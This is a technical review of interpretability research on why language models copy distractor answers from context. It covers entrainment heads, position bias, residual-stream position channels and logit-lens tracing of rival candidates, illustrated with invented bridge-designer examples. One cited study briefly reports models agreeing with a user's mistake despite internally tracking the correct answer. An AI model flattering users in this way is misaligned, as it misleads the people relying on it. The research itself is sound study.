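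$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\left[\log P(c_i \mid c,q,c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q,c_{<i})\right].$$

Each term compares the probability of the next token with and without the sentence in the prompt, assuming the model has already written the earlier part of the sentence, $c_{<i}$.

Liu and Chu trained switches for 16 relations in six models, adding a loss term that kept the models' answers without context close to the original ones. A head counted as shared if at least eight of the 16 searches in that model selected it. Shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Liu and Chu say they are the first to identify heads that generalize across relations.

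| Heads switched off | Entrainment per token | Change in accuracy without context |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.02 | – |
| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 points |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | −6.8 points |

Liu and Chu found that removing the relation-specific heads reduced entrainment much more than removing the shared ones, whereas Zheng and Shi found that removing the shared heads was slightly more effective. One likely reason is that Zheng and Shi used 80 heads in every set, while Liu and Chu kept only the heads that many searches agreed on. In both studies, removing the shared heads did less harm to ordinary recall.

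Much of the sentence-level effect could be ordinary induction. When the model predicts "France", it has just read "Paris is part of" for the second time. The measure therefore cannot separate induction from copying that does not depend on a repeated cue.

Liu and Chu also had the models write their own answers. A true fact about another subject lowered average accuracy from 74.1% to 55.9%. Most of this loss came from the three base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. Their accuracy fell by 13 to 49 percentage points, while changes for the instruction-tuned versions ranged from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 0.6. An earlier fact can therefore cause errors, but these figures don't show how often the wrong answer was the distractor.

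With the fact present, switching off the shared heads raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% on the questions used for the ablation tests.

### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how entrainment changes with model size across seven similarly trained Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, to the increase in the distractor's logit, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A negative $b$ means that entrainment falls as models grow.

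| Text before the question | Increase at 111M | Increase at 13B | $b$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False answer to the same question | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| True fact of the same kind | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
| Unrelated fact | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

The exponents had the same signs in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models were less affected by plausible wrong answers but copied unrelated words more strongly. The false statements in this study, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", were about the subject of the question, so they also directly contradicted the model's memory.

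True facts of the same kind are the closest match to the bridge passages. They made the average margin negative in the three smallest Cerebras-GPT models. At 111 million parameters, the margin fell from +1.62 to −4.09, so the distractor usually had the higher logit. At 13 billion parameters, the margin fell only from +4.93 to +4.37. The larger model boosted the distractor less and the correct answer more.

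Kukreja, Sah and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using stored knowledge to reject unsuitable candidates. If so, larger models might not do better with invented bridges, since they have no stored knowledge about them. The study did not examine individual heads, so it cannot show whether larger models have weaker entrainment heads or stronger competing heads.

In Liu and Chu's experiments with whole sentences, entrainment by true statements fell as model size increased, but entrainment by false statements about the subject of the question rose slightly.

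### When the right answer must also come from the prompt

In the head-removal experiments, a model scores better when it ignores the earlier fact. The correct answer comes from the model's memory, so a head that copies from the prompt mostly makes the distractor more likely. In the bridge example, the same head might also copy Dahl.

Suppose the entrainment heads add 5 to Moe's logit and 4 to Dahl's, and the rest of the model contributes equally to both. The margin is −1, so the model ranks Moe above Dahl. Removing the heads raises the margin to 0, which only ties the two names. It also lowers both logits by at least 4, so a name from neither passage could now rank first. If the heads had instead added 5 to Dahl's logit and 4 to Moe's, removing them would have eliminated Dahl's correct lead.

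Most of the tests for side effects do not address this problem, because the examples in the translation and spelling tasks show the model what to do but do not contain the answer. Zheng and Shi also tested artificial mappings that the model had to learn from the prompt. With the shared heads off, the model still ranked the correct answer first on 31.6% of prompts, the same as before, but ranked it in the top ten on only 61.0%, down from 66.9%. This suggests that the model became somewhat worse at using information from the prompt, though it was not very accurate to begin with.

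*The Intrusion Pathway* tested helpful passages more directly, but used its own set of heads. In five models, the 20 strongest intrusion heads included three to six of the 20 heads that contributed most to copying an answer stated in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers excluded the heads that appeared in both groups, then stopped each group from attending to a sentence that stated the answer. Blocking the intrusion heads lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.06, while blocking the copying heads lowered it by 0.49, so the harmful and helpful roles were partly separable.

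In a broader intervention, the researchers replaced the outputs of all middle-layer heads at the last position with outputs from a prompt without context. This recovered 41% to 90% of the logit lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from a helpful sentence. These tests, too, used facts that the models could recall from memory.

A closer test would run the switch search on bridge prompts that the model answers incorrectly, with Dahl as the gold answer and Moe as the distractor. Removing a head that promotes both names equally would then leave the margin between them unchanged, so the objective would favour heads that promote Moe more than Dahl.

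## Why the first and last passages have an advantage

The order of the passages can change a model's answer even when their content stays the same. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models were most accurate when it came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when the document was in the middle.

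### How much position matters in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. Each prompt contained 20 documents, with the gold document in one of five places. In English, the gap between the best and worst place was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 to 3.5 points for the other seven. Most models still did slightly better when the gold document was at either end. Position made less difference when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering.

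These prompts were fairly easy because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, so few of them would have contained a plausible wrong answer. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used wrong documents that a search system had retrieved for the same question, and found a clear dip in the middle for Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Those models are older than Qwen3, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the harder documents.

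The curve is not always U-shaped. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models on questions about images and retrieved text, moving the gold passage while keeping the distractors and their order the same. The first position had an advantage, but the last did not.

### The pull towards early text

Early passages have an advantage partly because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has four tokens, and each attends equally to every token it can. After one layer, the fourth token's state is an equal mixture of all four.

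In the second layer, however, the states it reads are already mixtures. The first token's state still consists entirely of the first token, which also makes up half of the second state, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The fourth token averages these four states, so the first token's share becomes

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)=\frac{25}{48}.$$

The same calculation gives the second, third and fourth tokens 13/48, 7/48 and 3/48. The first token supplies more than half of the final state, although no attention head gave it more weight than the other tokens it could attend to.

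Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the general formula. In a long text, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the length, and let $H$ be the number of layers. The token's influence on the last position, relative to the average token's, is

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

Halfway through the text, this value is 0.69 after two layers, 0.24 after three and about 0.001 after six. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for attention that depends on content. In a network with only causal attention layers and bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

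Real models do not end up with only the first token, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose that each layer keeps half of a token's existing state and takes the other half from attention. The shares at the fourth token are then:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
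| Two layers, half of each state kept | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The last row is already U-shaped. Chowdhury measured the same pattern in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, so the pattern exists before training. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) proves that a U-shape with a single low point also arises in another simplified attention model.

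Trained models fit this account fairly well. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly each layer's attention contributes relative to the existing stream, then predicted each token's influence on the final state in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the predicted and measured influence profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only account. But a passage can influence the final state without supplying the answer, so these profiles do not measure accuracy.

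Trained models also tend to give the first token a lot of attention, whatever that token is, a pattern known as an attention sink. Wu and colleagues link sinks to the same accumulation of early influence. The first token usually comes before the first passage, so a sink does not by itself favour the name in that passage.

### The pull towards recent text

Keeping part of each state mainly helps the last token, which is in the question rather than a passage. An advantage for the last passage requires a longer-range effect, which position encodings can produce.

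The simplest case is ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. With a penalty of $m$ per token, the score of a token $x$ positions back drops by $mx$. If $m$ is 0.1, the score of a token 10 positions back drops by 1, which cuts its weight relative to the current token to about 37% of what it would be without the penalty.

Over many layers, this penalty competes with the accumulation of early influence. Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token $x$ positions back, at layer $t$, is roughly proportional to

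$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}, \qquad\text{with a peak near}\qquad x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes through intermediate tokens, and the exponential is the accumulated penalty. For $t=10$ and $m=0.1$, the peak is about 95 tokens back. Raising $m$ to 0.5 moves it to about 15 tokens back, while doubling the depth doubles the distance. RoPE's rotations have a similar but much weaker effect, assuming that a model relies on the components that rotate most slowly.

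Wu and colleagues then trained small attention networks to return the label of an item from a list of eight, using training data with no positional bias. In the test, the same item appeared at two places and only one of its labels counted as correct, so the network could choose between them only by position. Deeper networks preferred the earlier label more strongly, and both ALiBi and RoPE weakened that preference.

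Accuracy became U-shaped only when the training data favoured the first and last places. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang reached a similar conclusion in another paper called *Lost in the Middle* (2025). Training on tasks that required recall from far back produced an advantage for early positions, training on tasks that depended on recent text produced one for late positions, and training on both produced the U-shape. The architecture therefore makes some preferences easier to learn, but the training data help determine which ones a model has.

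### Subtracting position from attention

If position adds attention that has nothing to do with relevance, removing that extra attention should help the middle passages. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tested this idea by treating the attention on document $d$ at place $k$ as a sum:

$$\text{attention}(d,k)=\text{relevance}(d)+\text{bias}(k)+\text{noise}.$$

Position bias can be estimated by putting the same dummy document in each position and measuring the attention it receives. Subtracting this from the attention a real passage receives in that position corrects for the bias. Suppose the Halden passage comes first and receives 0.30, while the Varden passage comes tenth and receives 0.15. If the dummy receives 0.25 in first place and 0.05 in tenth, the corrected scores are 0.05 for Halden and 0.10 for Varden, so the Varden passage now ranks higher.

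Before the correction, the attention scores of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, ranked the gold document among the top three in only 20.5% of cases when it was in the middle of 20 documents, compared with 15% for random ranking. The correction raised this to 68.3%, so the model had partly identified the right document even though position dominated its attention.

Hsieh and colleagues then redistributed attention among the documents according to the corrected scores. When the gold document was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points across two models and two datasets. This is causal evidence that attention affects the answer. However, the intervention both removed the position bias and directed more attention to documents that scored as relevant, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

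They also examined the wrong answers given when the gold document was in tenth place. In 74% of these cases, the document whose wording best matched the answer was in the half that received more attention. We would expect this if position leads the model to copy from the wrong passage, but it is only a correlation. A document might receive more attention because the model is already using it.

### Position information in the residual stream

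Position can also affect a head through the hidden states it reads. Yu, Jiang and colleagues studied this in Mistral-7B with lists of 50 key-value pairs (*Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, 2024). The model had to return the value for one key, so the other 49 values were distractors of the same type.

In layers 2 to 8, the researchers stopped the gold pair's tokens from attending to anything before that pair, so that the tokens' states would resemble those of the first pair in the list. Attention to the gold pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, which the researchers had not changed, and accuracy rose too. The intervention worked wherever the gold pair stood, and it raised attention to pairs in the middle almost to the level at the beginning. But it also kept information about earlier pairs out of the gold pair's states, so less interference from those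 pairs could explain some of the gain.

Yu and colleagues next looked for single coordinates of the residual stream that rise or fall steadily with token position. They multiplied one such coordinate by a factor below 1, only when middle layers computed attention from the last token. On lists of 140 pairs, this raised Gemma-1.1-7B's average accuracy from 82.3% to 97.5%. In Vicuna-7B, a factor above 1 moved attention towards the beginning, and a negative factor moved it towards the end. This gradual response is good evidence that the heads use position information carried by the coordinate.

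However, the repair was unreliable. In Llama-2-13B, average accuracy on the lists fell from 71.0% to 53.9%, and accuracy for the first pair fell from 74.2% to 41.2%. An earlier method, Ms-PoE, which rescales the position encoding separately for each head, failed more severely on two other models, reducing accuracy to 0% in Gemma-1.1-7B and 2.2% in Qwen1.5-7B. Yu and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5 is already nearly perfect on such retrieval tests, so their method can improve little there.

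### Retraining on shuffled passages

Later work has changed what the model learns instead of correcting its attention during use. Ma and colleagues observe that search systems usually list the most plausible documents first. If training prompts keep that order, convincing wrong documents cluster near the start, and a model can reduce its errors by giving early documents less weight.

They confirmed this by retraining Vicuna-7B on the same questions and target answers, changing only the order of the documents. Training with the documents in search order shifted accuracy in favour of documents near the end of the prompt, and reversing that order shifted it back. Always placing the gold document late produced the largest shift towards the end.

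Their repair removes these clues by shuffling the distractors and putting the gold document in a random place. The training target is the answer the model gives when it reads the gold document alone. These are the accuracies for Vicuna-7B with 20 documents:

| Place of the gold document | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before retraining | 62.8% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 63.5% |
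| After retraining | 58.4% | 61.5% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 73.9% |

In the retrained model, the dip in the middle disappeared, but accuracy rose towards the end. Ma and colleagues traced this rise to RoPE, the model's position encoding. When they reduced the rotation between consecutive tokens within the documents, the retrained model's accuracy curve became flatter, but the original model's dip became deeper.

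They also separated the attention scores of 20 retrieval heads into a position-dependent part and a content-dependent part. Retraining reduced the ratio of the position part to the content part from 1.15 to 0.72. Changing only the value and output matrices worked as well as changing all four attention matrices, while changing only the query and key matrices worked less well. The heads matched more accurately mainly because they received better information from earlier layers.

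### When the order changes which answer wins

More attention to the right passage does not guarantee a better answer. Ma and colleagues compared their method with one that trains attention heads to attend to the gold document. That method increased attention to the document three times as much as theirs did, but its average accuracy was lower, at 63.4% compared with 65.3%.

Lower accuracy in the middle is also weak evidence that position favours a particular wrong entity. Of these experiments, the key-value tests are the most like the bridge prompt, because their pairs do not contradict each other. But even for these, Yu and colleagues reported only how often the model returned the right value, not which wrong values it returned.

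Experiments that reverse the order of the same two candidates provide more direct evidence. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions using one correct and one incorrect document. Swapping their order changed the answer in 11.4% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the model. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first. Putting the incorrect one first lowered the average score margin by 1.40.

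*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 also favoured the first of two disagreeing documents in all ten conditions tested. The strength of the preference varied about fivefold with the wording. An induction head could have matched the repeated phrase before each answer, but removing that phrase did not eliminate the preference. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that early text disproportionately influenced how models resolved conflicts.

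*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models tended to favour evidence placed later in the prompt, though Gemma was less sensitive to the order than some Qwen3 models. With only two passages, one is first and the other is last, so the U-shape alone does not predict which one a model will favour.

These experiments show that order can change the answer when sources disagree. The small networks that Wu and colleagues trained provide similar evidence of order effects under conflict, because the same item had two different labels. The bridge passages do not disagree, so a model that correctly matched "Varden" would have no conflict to resolve. Position would matter most when that match was weak, for example in the middle of a long list, where the positional signal is also blurred.

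### A wrong number in the last place

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) studied a similar choice between numbers in a model's own written solution. The main experiments used school arithmetic problems and small models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. For problems that a model had solved correctly, Liu inserted a wrong number after the step that gave the answer, then had the model write its final answer.

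When the added text presented a random wrong number as the answer, Qwen copied it 88% of the time and Llama 87%. Without the addition, they gave the right answer at least 98% of the time. A second experiment kept the wrong number in last place and changed only the words around it:

| How the wrong number appeared | Qwen2.5-1.5B copied it | Llama-3.2-1B copied it |
|---|---:|---:|
| "The answer is" and the number | 89.3% | 87.7% |
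| "Should be" and the number | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note:" and the number | 20.6% | 33.9% |

A number in the last position therefore has an advantage, but much of the effect depends on wording that presents it as the answer. Such wording could also lead the model to treat the number as a correction. In the bridge example, a closing line such as "so the answer is Moe" should be more likely to mislead the model than a final passage that only mentions Moe.

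Liu tested position more directly by shuffling the steps of the solution and varying where the correct answer step appeared. Moving it from the beginning to three-quarters of the way through raised accuracy by 7 points in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Moving it to the end added another 31 points in Qwen and 20 in Llama. A gradual preference for recent text would not produce such a jump. Stretching the distances in the position encoding by a factor of 2.5 had no measurable effect on accuracy, so RoPE's distance effect is an unlikely cause.

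The wrong number also kept the models from using the correct steps before it. When Liu kept those steps but replaced the final answer with a wrong number, accuracy was 7.6% in Qwen and 8.4% in Llama. When Liu cut the solution off before the answer, leaving no wrong number to copy, accuracy rose to 39.9% in Qwen and 18.3% in Llama.

A number that already had another role in the solution was a closer equivalent of Moe. Llama was much better than Qwen at rejecting such numbers. When the last number was a subtotal from an earlier step, Llama copied it in only 25% of cases, compared with 86% for Qwen.

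Liu also removed the heads that attended most to the correct answer. Removing five of them lowered Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing random sets of five had no effect on average. Qwen's accuracy did not change when Liu removed its top five, but it fell by 33.5 points when Liu replaced the outputs of 20 heads with their averages. These tests identify heads that help to copy the right answer, but they do not show that the same heads cause the model to prefer a wrong number in last place.

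Gemma-2-2B copied the wrong number less often than some other small models, at a rate of 12% to 19% in a subset of tests. Among larger models, Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 4.5% to 31.7% of the time, depending on the type of number.

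## Following the two candidates through the layers

A model that answers "Moe" may have ranked Dahl higher until the last few layers, or it may never have done so. Decoding the residual stream after every layer can help distinguish these cases.

### Plotting the margin

The measurement uses the last token before the answer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, sets out a recipe: feed the model its own text up to that token, apply the logit lens at every layer and subtract one candidate's logit from the other's. For the bridges, the margin after layer $\ell$ is

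$$m_\ell = \frac{(u_{\text{Dahl}} - u_{\text{Moe}})\cdot h_\ell}{S},$$

where $S$ is the final layer's rescaling factor. The logit lens normally recomputes $S$ at each layer. That changes the size of the margin but not its sign, and keeping $S$ fixed lets the steps add up. Here is an invented trace for a six-layer model that is asked about the Varden Bridge and answers "Moe":

| Layer | Added by attention | Added by feed-forward | Dahl's logit | Moe's logit | Margin |
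|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.9 | +0.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 | +1.2 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 7.4 | 6.0 | +1.4 |
| 5 | −1.9 | −0.1 | 10.4 | 11.0 | −0.6 |
| 6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 14.2 | 15.0 | −0.8 |

The margin turns negative at layer 5 and stays negative, so layer 5 is the crossing layer. It raises Moe's logit by 5.0 and Dahl's by 3.0, so it does not suppress Dahl.

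*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* excludes cases in which the final layer's result contradicts what the model wrote or barely supports it. For example, a bridge trace that ended at −0.05 would be a poor basis for locating a decision.

A model may also prefer one name whatever the question is. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, cancels such preferences by subtracting the margins of two matched prompts. With the bridges, one would keep the passages and ask about each bridge in turn:

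$$D_\ell = m_\ell(\text{Varden}) - m_\ell(\text{Halden}).$$

Suppose that at some layer the margin is +0.4 when the question names Varden and +0.8 when it names Halden. "Dahl" leads in both cases, but $D_\ell$ is −0.4, so the question is moving the preference in the wrong direction. The positive margin for Varden comes only from a general preference for "Dahl".

### Dividing each step among components

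The two columns of additions in the table come from direct logit attribution. This method takes what a component writes to the last position and calculates its contribution to the margin. If layer $\ell$'s attention heads write $a_\ell$ and its feed-forward network writes $f_\ell$, then

$$m_\ell - m_{\ell-1} = \frac{(u_{\text{Dahl}} - u_{\text{Moe}})\cdot a_\ell}{S} + \frac{(u_{\text{Dahl}} - u_{\text{Moe}})\cdot f_\ell}{S}.$$

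In layer 5, the margin falls by 2.0, and attention accounts for 1.9 of that. Since $a_\ell$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, the same calculation works for single heads and might show that one head accounts for 1.6 of the fall.

The method misses any effect a component has through later components, such as the effect of the inhibition heads on the name movers in GPT-2 small. In the bridge example, a head in layer 3 could direct the heads in layer 5 to the Halden passage and still have an attribution close to zero.

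### Testing the crossing layer

Patching can test whether layer 5's attention output causes the wrong answer, but it requires a similar prompt that the model answers correctly. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) made such prompts in *When Context Changes* by keeping every candidate in place and renaming the entities that the competing candidates belonged to. Here, "the Halden Bridge" could become "the Orrin Library", with Moe still named as its designer.

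Suppose the model answers this version correctly with a margin of +2.0, and copying layer 5's attention output at the last position from this run into the failed run raises that run's margin from −0.8 to +1.3. This recovers 75% of the 2.8-point difference, which is good evidence that this output carries most of the error.

The error may have begun before layer 5. The next step would be to copy the whole residual stream at the last position just before that layer. If that recovered about as much, the stream must already have contained something that led layer 5 to Moe, even though the lens showed Dahl ahead by 1.4. A pointer to the wrong place in the list could do this without showing up in the lens, because it contains no name to decode.

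### Three shapes of trace

These invented margins all end at −0.8 but suggest different explanations:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dahl never leads | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Dahl leads and is overtaken | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| The names rise together | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

If Dahl never leads, the likely causes are a bad binding or a lookup that ended at Halden. If Dahl leads and Moe then overtakes it, the model probably retrieved the right name, and the search should focus on later heads that copy Moe or suppress Dahl. If the two names rise together, the model has probably copied both, and a small difference in a late layer decides between them.

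### When the right answer leads and then loses

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports a lead that disappears in the later layers. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, eight worked examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At layers 9 to 11, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" in about 100% of cases, but by layer 14 it did so in none. When the examples had a balanced mixture of labels, the score was also about 100% in the middle layers but ended at 49%.

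Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it, but the accuracy score covers only descriptions of dogs. If the middle layers favoured "dog" whatever the description, they would also score 100%. The fall to 49% with balanced labels makes such a bias more plausible, since nothing in those prompts should have overridden a correct answer. Taking the difference between the margins for dog and cat descriptions, as Deng's method does, would help to show which explanation is right.

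Liu also copied activations from matched prompts with correct labels. Copying layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together recovered 89% of the lost probability of "dog", while copying layer 14, the most effective single layer, recovered only 6.7%. The causes of the override are spread over many layers, including some where "dog" still appeared more likely, even though the override looks abrupt through the lens.

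The same study shows that attribution and ablation can give conflicting results. In Pythia-1B, direct logit attribution ranked head 5 of layer 10 as the strongest promoter of the wrong label. Replacing that head's output with its output from a matched prompt recovered 16.7% of the difference, more than for any other head. But setting the outputs of this head and the others with high attributions to zero did not restore the right answer, and it made the model worse on prompts with balanced labels. These heads seem to promote labels in general, so removing them also removes support for the right one.

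Large models may be less likely to lose the right answer in late layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) traced the signal for the correct answer in prompts that can lead a model to agree with a user's mistake. The signal peaked 73% of the way through Gemma-2-2B and 94% of the way through Mistral-7B, then weakened. In Llama-3.1-70B, it grew steadily until the last layer.

### When both candidates rise together

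*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study that traces two competing answers through a model's layers. Its prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small could copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple", and it favoured the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

Both answers' logits rose through the network, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward networks did. The suppression heads described earlier, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions against the copied answer. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the copied answer by five, the remembered answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%.

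These results don't carry over well to newer models or different prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. But when the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer about half the time. It did so only 5% of the time with the original wording, on a somewhat different set of facts. Much of the copied answer's advantage therefore came from the repetition.

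In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens showed almost nothing for either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared in the last layer. Attribution was also less useful for choosing which heads to intervene on. Disabling the head that most favoured the copied answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the remembered one, raised the share of remembered answers from 15% to only 22%.

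Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, followed a less direct kind of competition in Llama-3-8B. They put an irrelevant statement before a factual question, as in "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". The model answered "French" when given the question alone, but "Japanese" when the statement came first. It appeared to combine the type of answer the question called for, a language, with Honda's country.

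The early layers favoured a word for the type of answer, such as "languages", and particular languages rose only around the middle of the network. Cheng and colleagues compared 1,000 cases in which the context-based answer won with 1,000 in which the question-based answer won. The two groups developed as follows:

- Around layer 14, the logit of the question-based answer began to differ between the groups.
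- At layer 17, the logit of the context-based answer began to differ too.
- By layer 24, the context-based answer had overtaken the other in the cases that it went on to win.
- By layer 29, the final answer had the highest logit.

The average crossing was thus about ten layers after the first visible difference between the groups. Single cases can differ greatly from the average. In one example, "English" was still the top prediction after the last layer's attention heads, and that layer's feed-forward network then changed it to "Japanese".

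To test the layers' causal role, Cheng and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the irrelevant statement in layers 17 and 24. This lowered the average probability of the context-based answer by 12.4 percentage points and switched 465 of the 1,000 cases to the question-based answer. The same intervention in two random layers lowered the probability by 4.5 points. Layers 17 and 24 clearly matter, but more than half of the cases did not switch, so the statement must also influence the answer through other layers.

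"Japanese" and "French" both depended on the model's memory, whereas Moe and Dahl are written in the passages. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts that contained evidence for two rival rules, one correct and one corrupted, rather than for two names. The logit lens showed that models resolved the conflict in the final layers.

### When the right answer starts behind

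A model can favour the wrong answer through much of the network and still give the right one. Deng tested 17 models with pairs of prompts that differed in a word such as "not". The models often favoured the wrong answer in the middle layers, and late layers corrected this. The preference for the wrong answer was stronger in questions about who did what to whom, which are closer to the bridge question because the model must attach each participant to the right role.

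Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B to check that the late layers made the correction. On the questions about roles, this changed 29.3% of the answers that had leaned most strongly the wrong way and 3.4% of those that had leaned least.

A bridge trace in which Dahl never leads therefore has two possible explanations. The lookup may have found the wrong passage, or the model may have started out as it does on questions it answers correctly, but the late correction didn't happen. Comparing the trace with traces from correctly answered bridge questions would help distinguish the two.

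### Two values from the same prompt

No published study seems to trace two candidates from separate passages layer by layer in a multi-document question. Yang and colleagues say mechanistic work is scarce even on contradictory passages. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) applies the logit lens to answers based on retrieved text, but it compares a prompt with and without a given sentence rather than two rival names.

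The nearest substitute is Guo and colleagues' work on outdated information. Their prompts assign a value to a variable and later replace that value with a new one, so both values are in the text but only the latest is correct. On one such task, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of the right variable.

Guo and colleagues took 120 failed prompts and copied in states from matching successful runs. Copying late-layer states recovered 78.1% of the difference in the margin, while copying early- and middle-layer states recovered −0.5%. The early- and middle-layer result is more informative, because copying a state from near the output usually copies the answer too. It suggests that the states replaced in those layers did not yet contain the difference between success and failure.

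Part of the cause lay in the attention keys, which the model computed while reading the text, before it came to choose an answer. Replacing the keys of the old values recovered 49.2% of the difference, while replacing the key of the current value made the margin worse. The correct value also remained available, since a probe on Qwen's final layer still assigned it an average probability of 84.8% when the model gave an old value.

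For the bridges, these results suggest that the model decides late between two available names, and that Moe's key matches the question too well. The comparison is imperfect because old and current values belong to the same variable, so the model must work out which is more recent, whereas Moe and Dahl belong to different bridges and the order of the passages is irrelevant.

### Misleading readings

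Raw logit lens readings can exaggerate a lead, especially before the late layers. Deng checked them with patchscopes, a method that copies a middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and has the model continue from it. In Llama-3-8B, the average lean towards the wrong answer was 0.72 when measured with the logit lens but 0.023 with patchscopes. An early lead for either name is therefore weak evidence until an intervention confirms it.

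The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch between a middle layer's format and the output's. For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that translate the state before decoding:

$$\tilde h_\ell = A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell .$$

Training the lens makes its decoded prediction resemble the model's final one, while the model's weights stay fixed. This can hide how errors develop. If the training prompts are bridge questions that the model usually gets wrong, the lens may learn to decode signs of a coming error as "Moe" and so hide a real lead for Dahl. Deng saw something similar when a tuned lens trained on the same kind of prompt as the test shrank the middle-layer lean towards the wrong answer, while one trained on general text restored it.

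The logit lens and the tuned lens often agree, so agreement between them is a weaker check than an intervention. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both lenses to judge whether a model had settled on an answer partway through its written reasoning. The two lenses agreed on at least 99.2% of these judgements, whereas the logit lens and patchscopes agreed on only about 75%. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 78.2% with logit lens features and 77.9% with tuned lens features.

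Names that begin with the same token cause a different problem. If the candidates were "Dahl" and "Dahlberg", and the tokenizer split the second into "Dahl" and "berg", their first tokens would be identical and the margin would be zero at every layer. The comparison has to start at the first token where the names differ. *In-Context Fixation* includes a test of this kind with the labels "very positive" and "very negative". Across three models, the probability of "very" was between 0.74 and 0.98 whichever label the examples favoured. Given "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80 to 0.86 after positive examples and 0.05 to 0.17 after negative ones.

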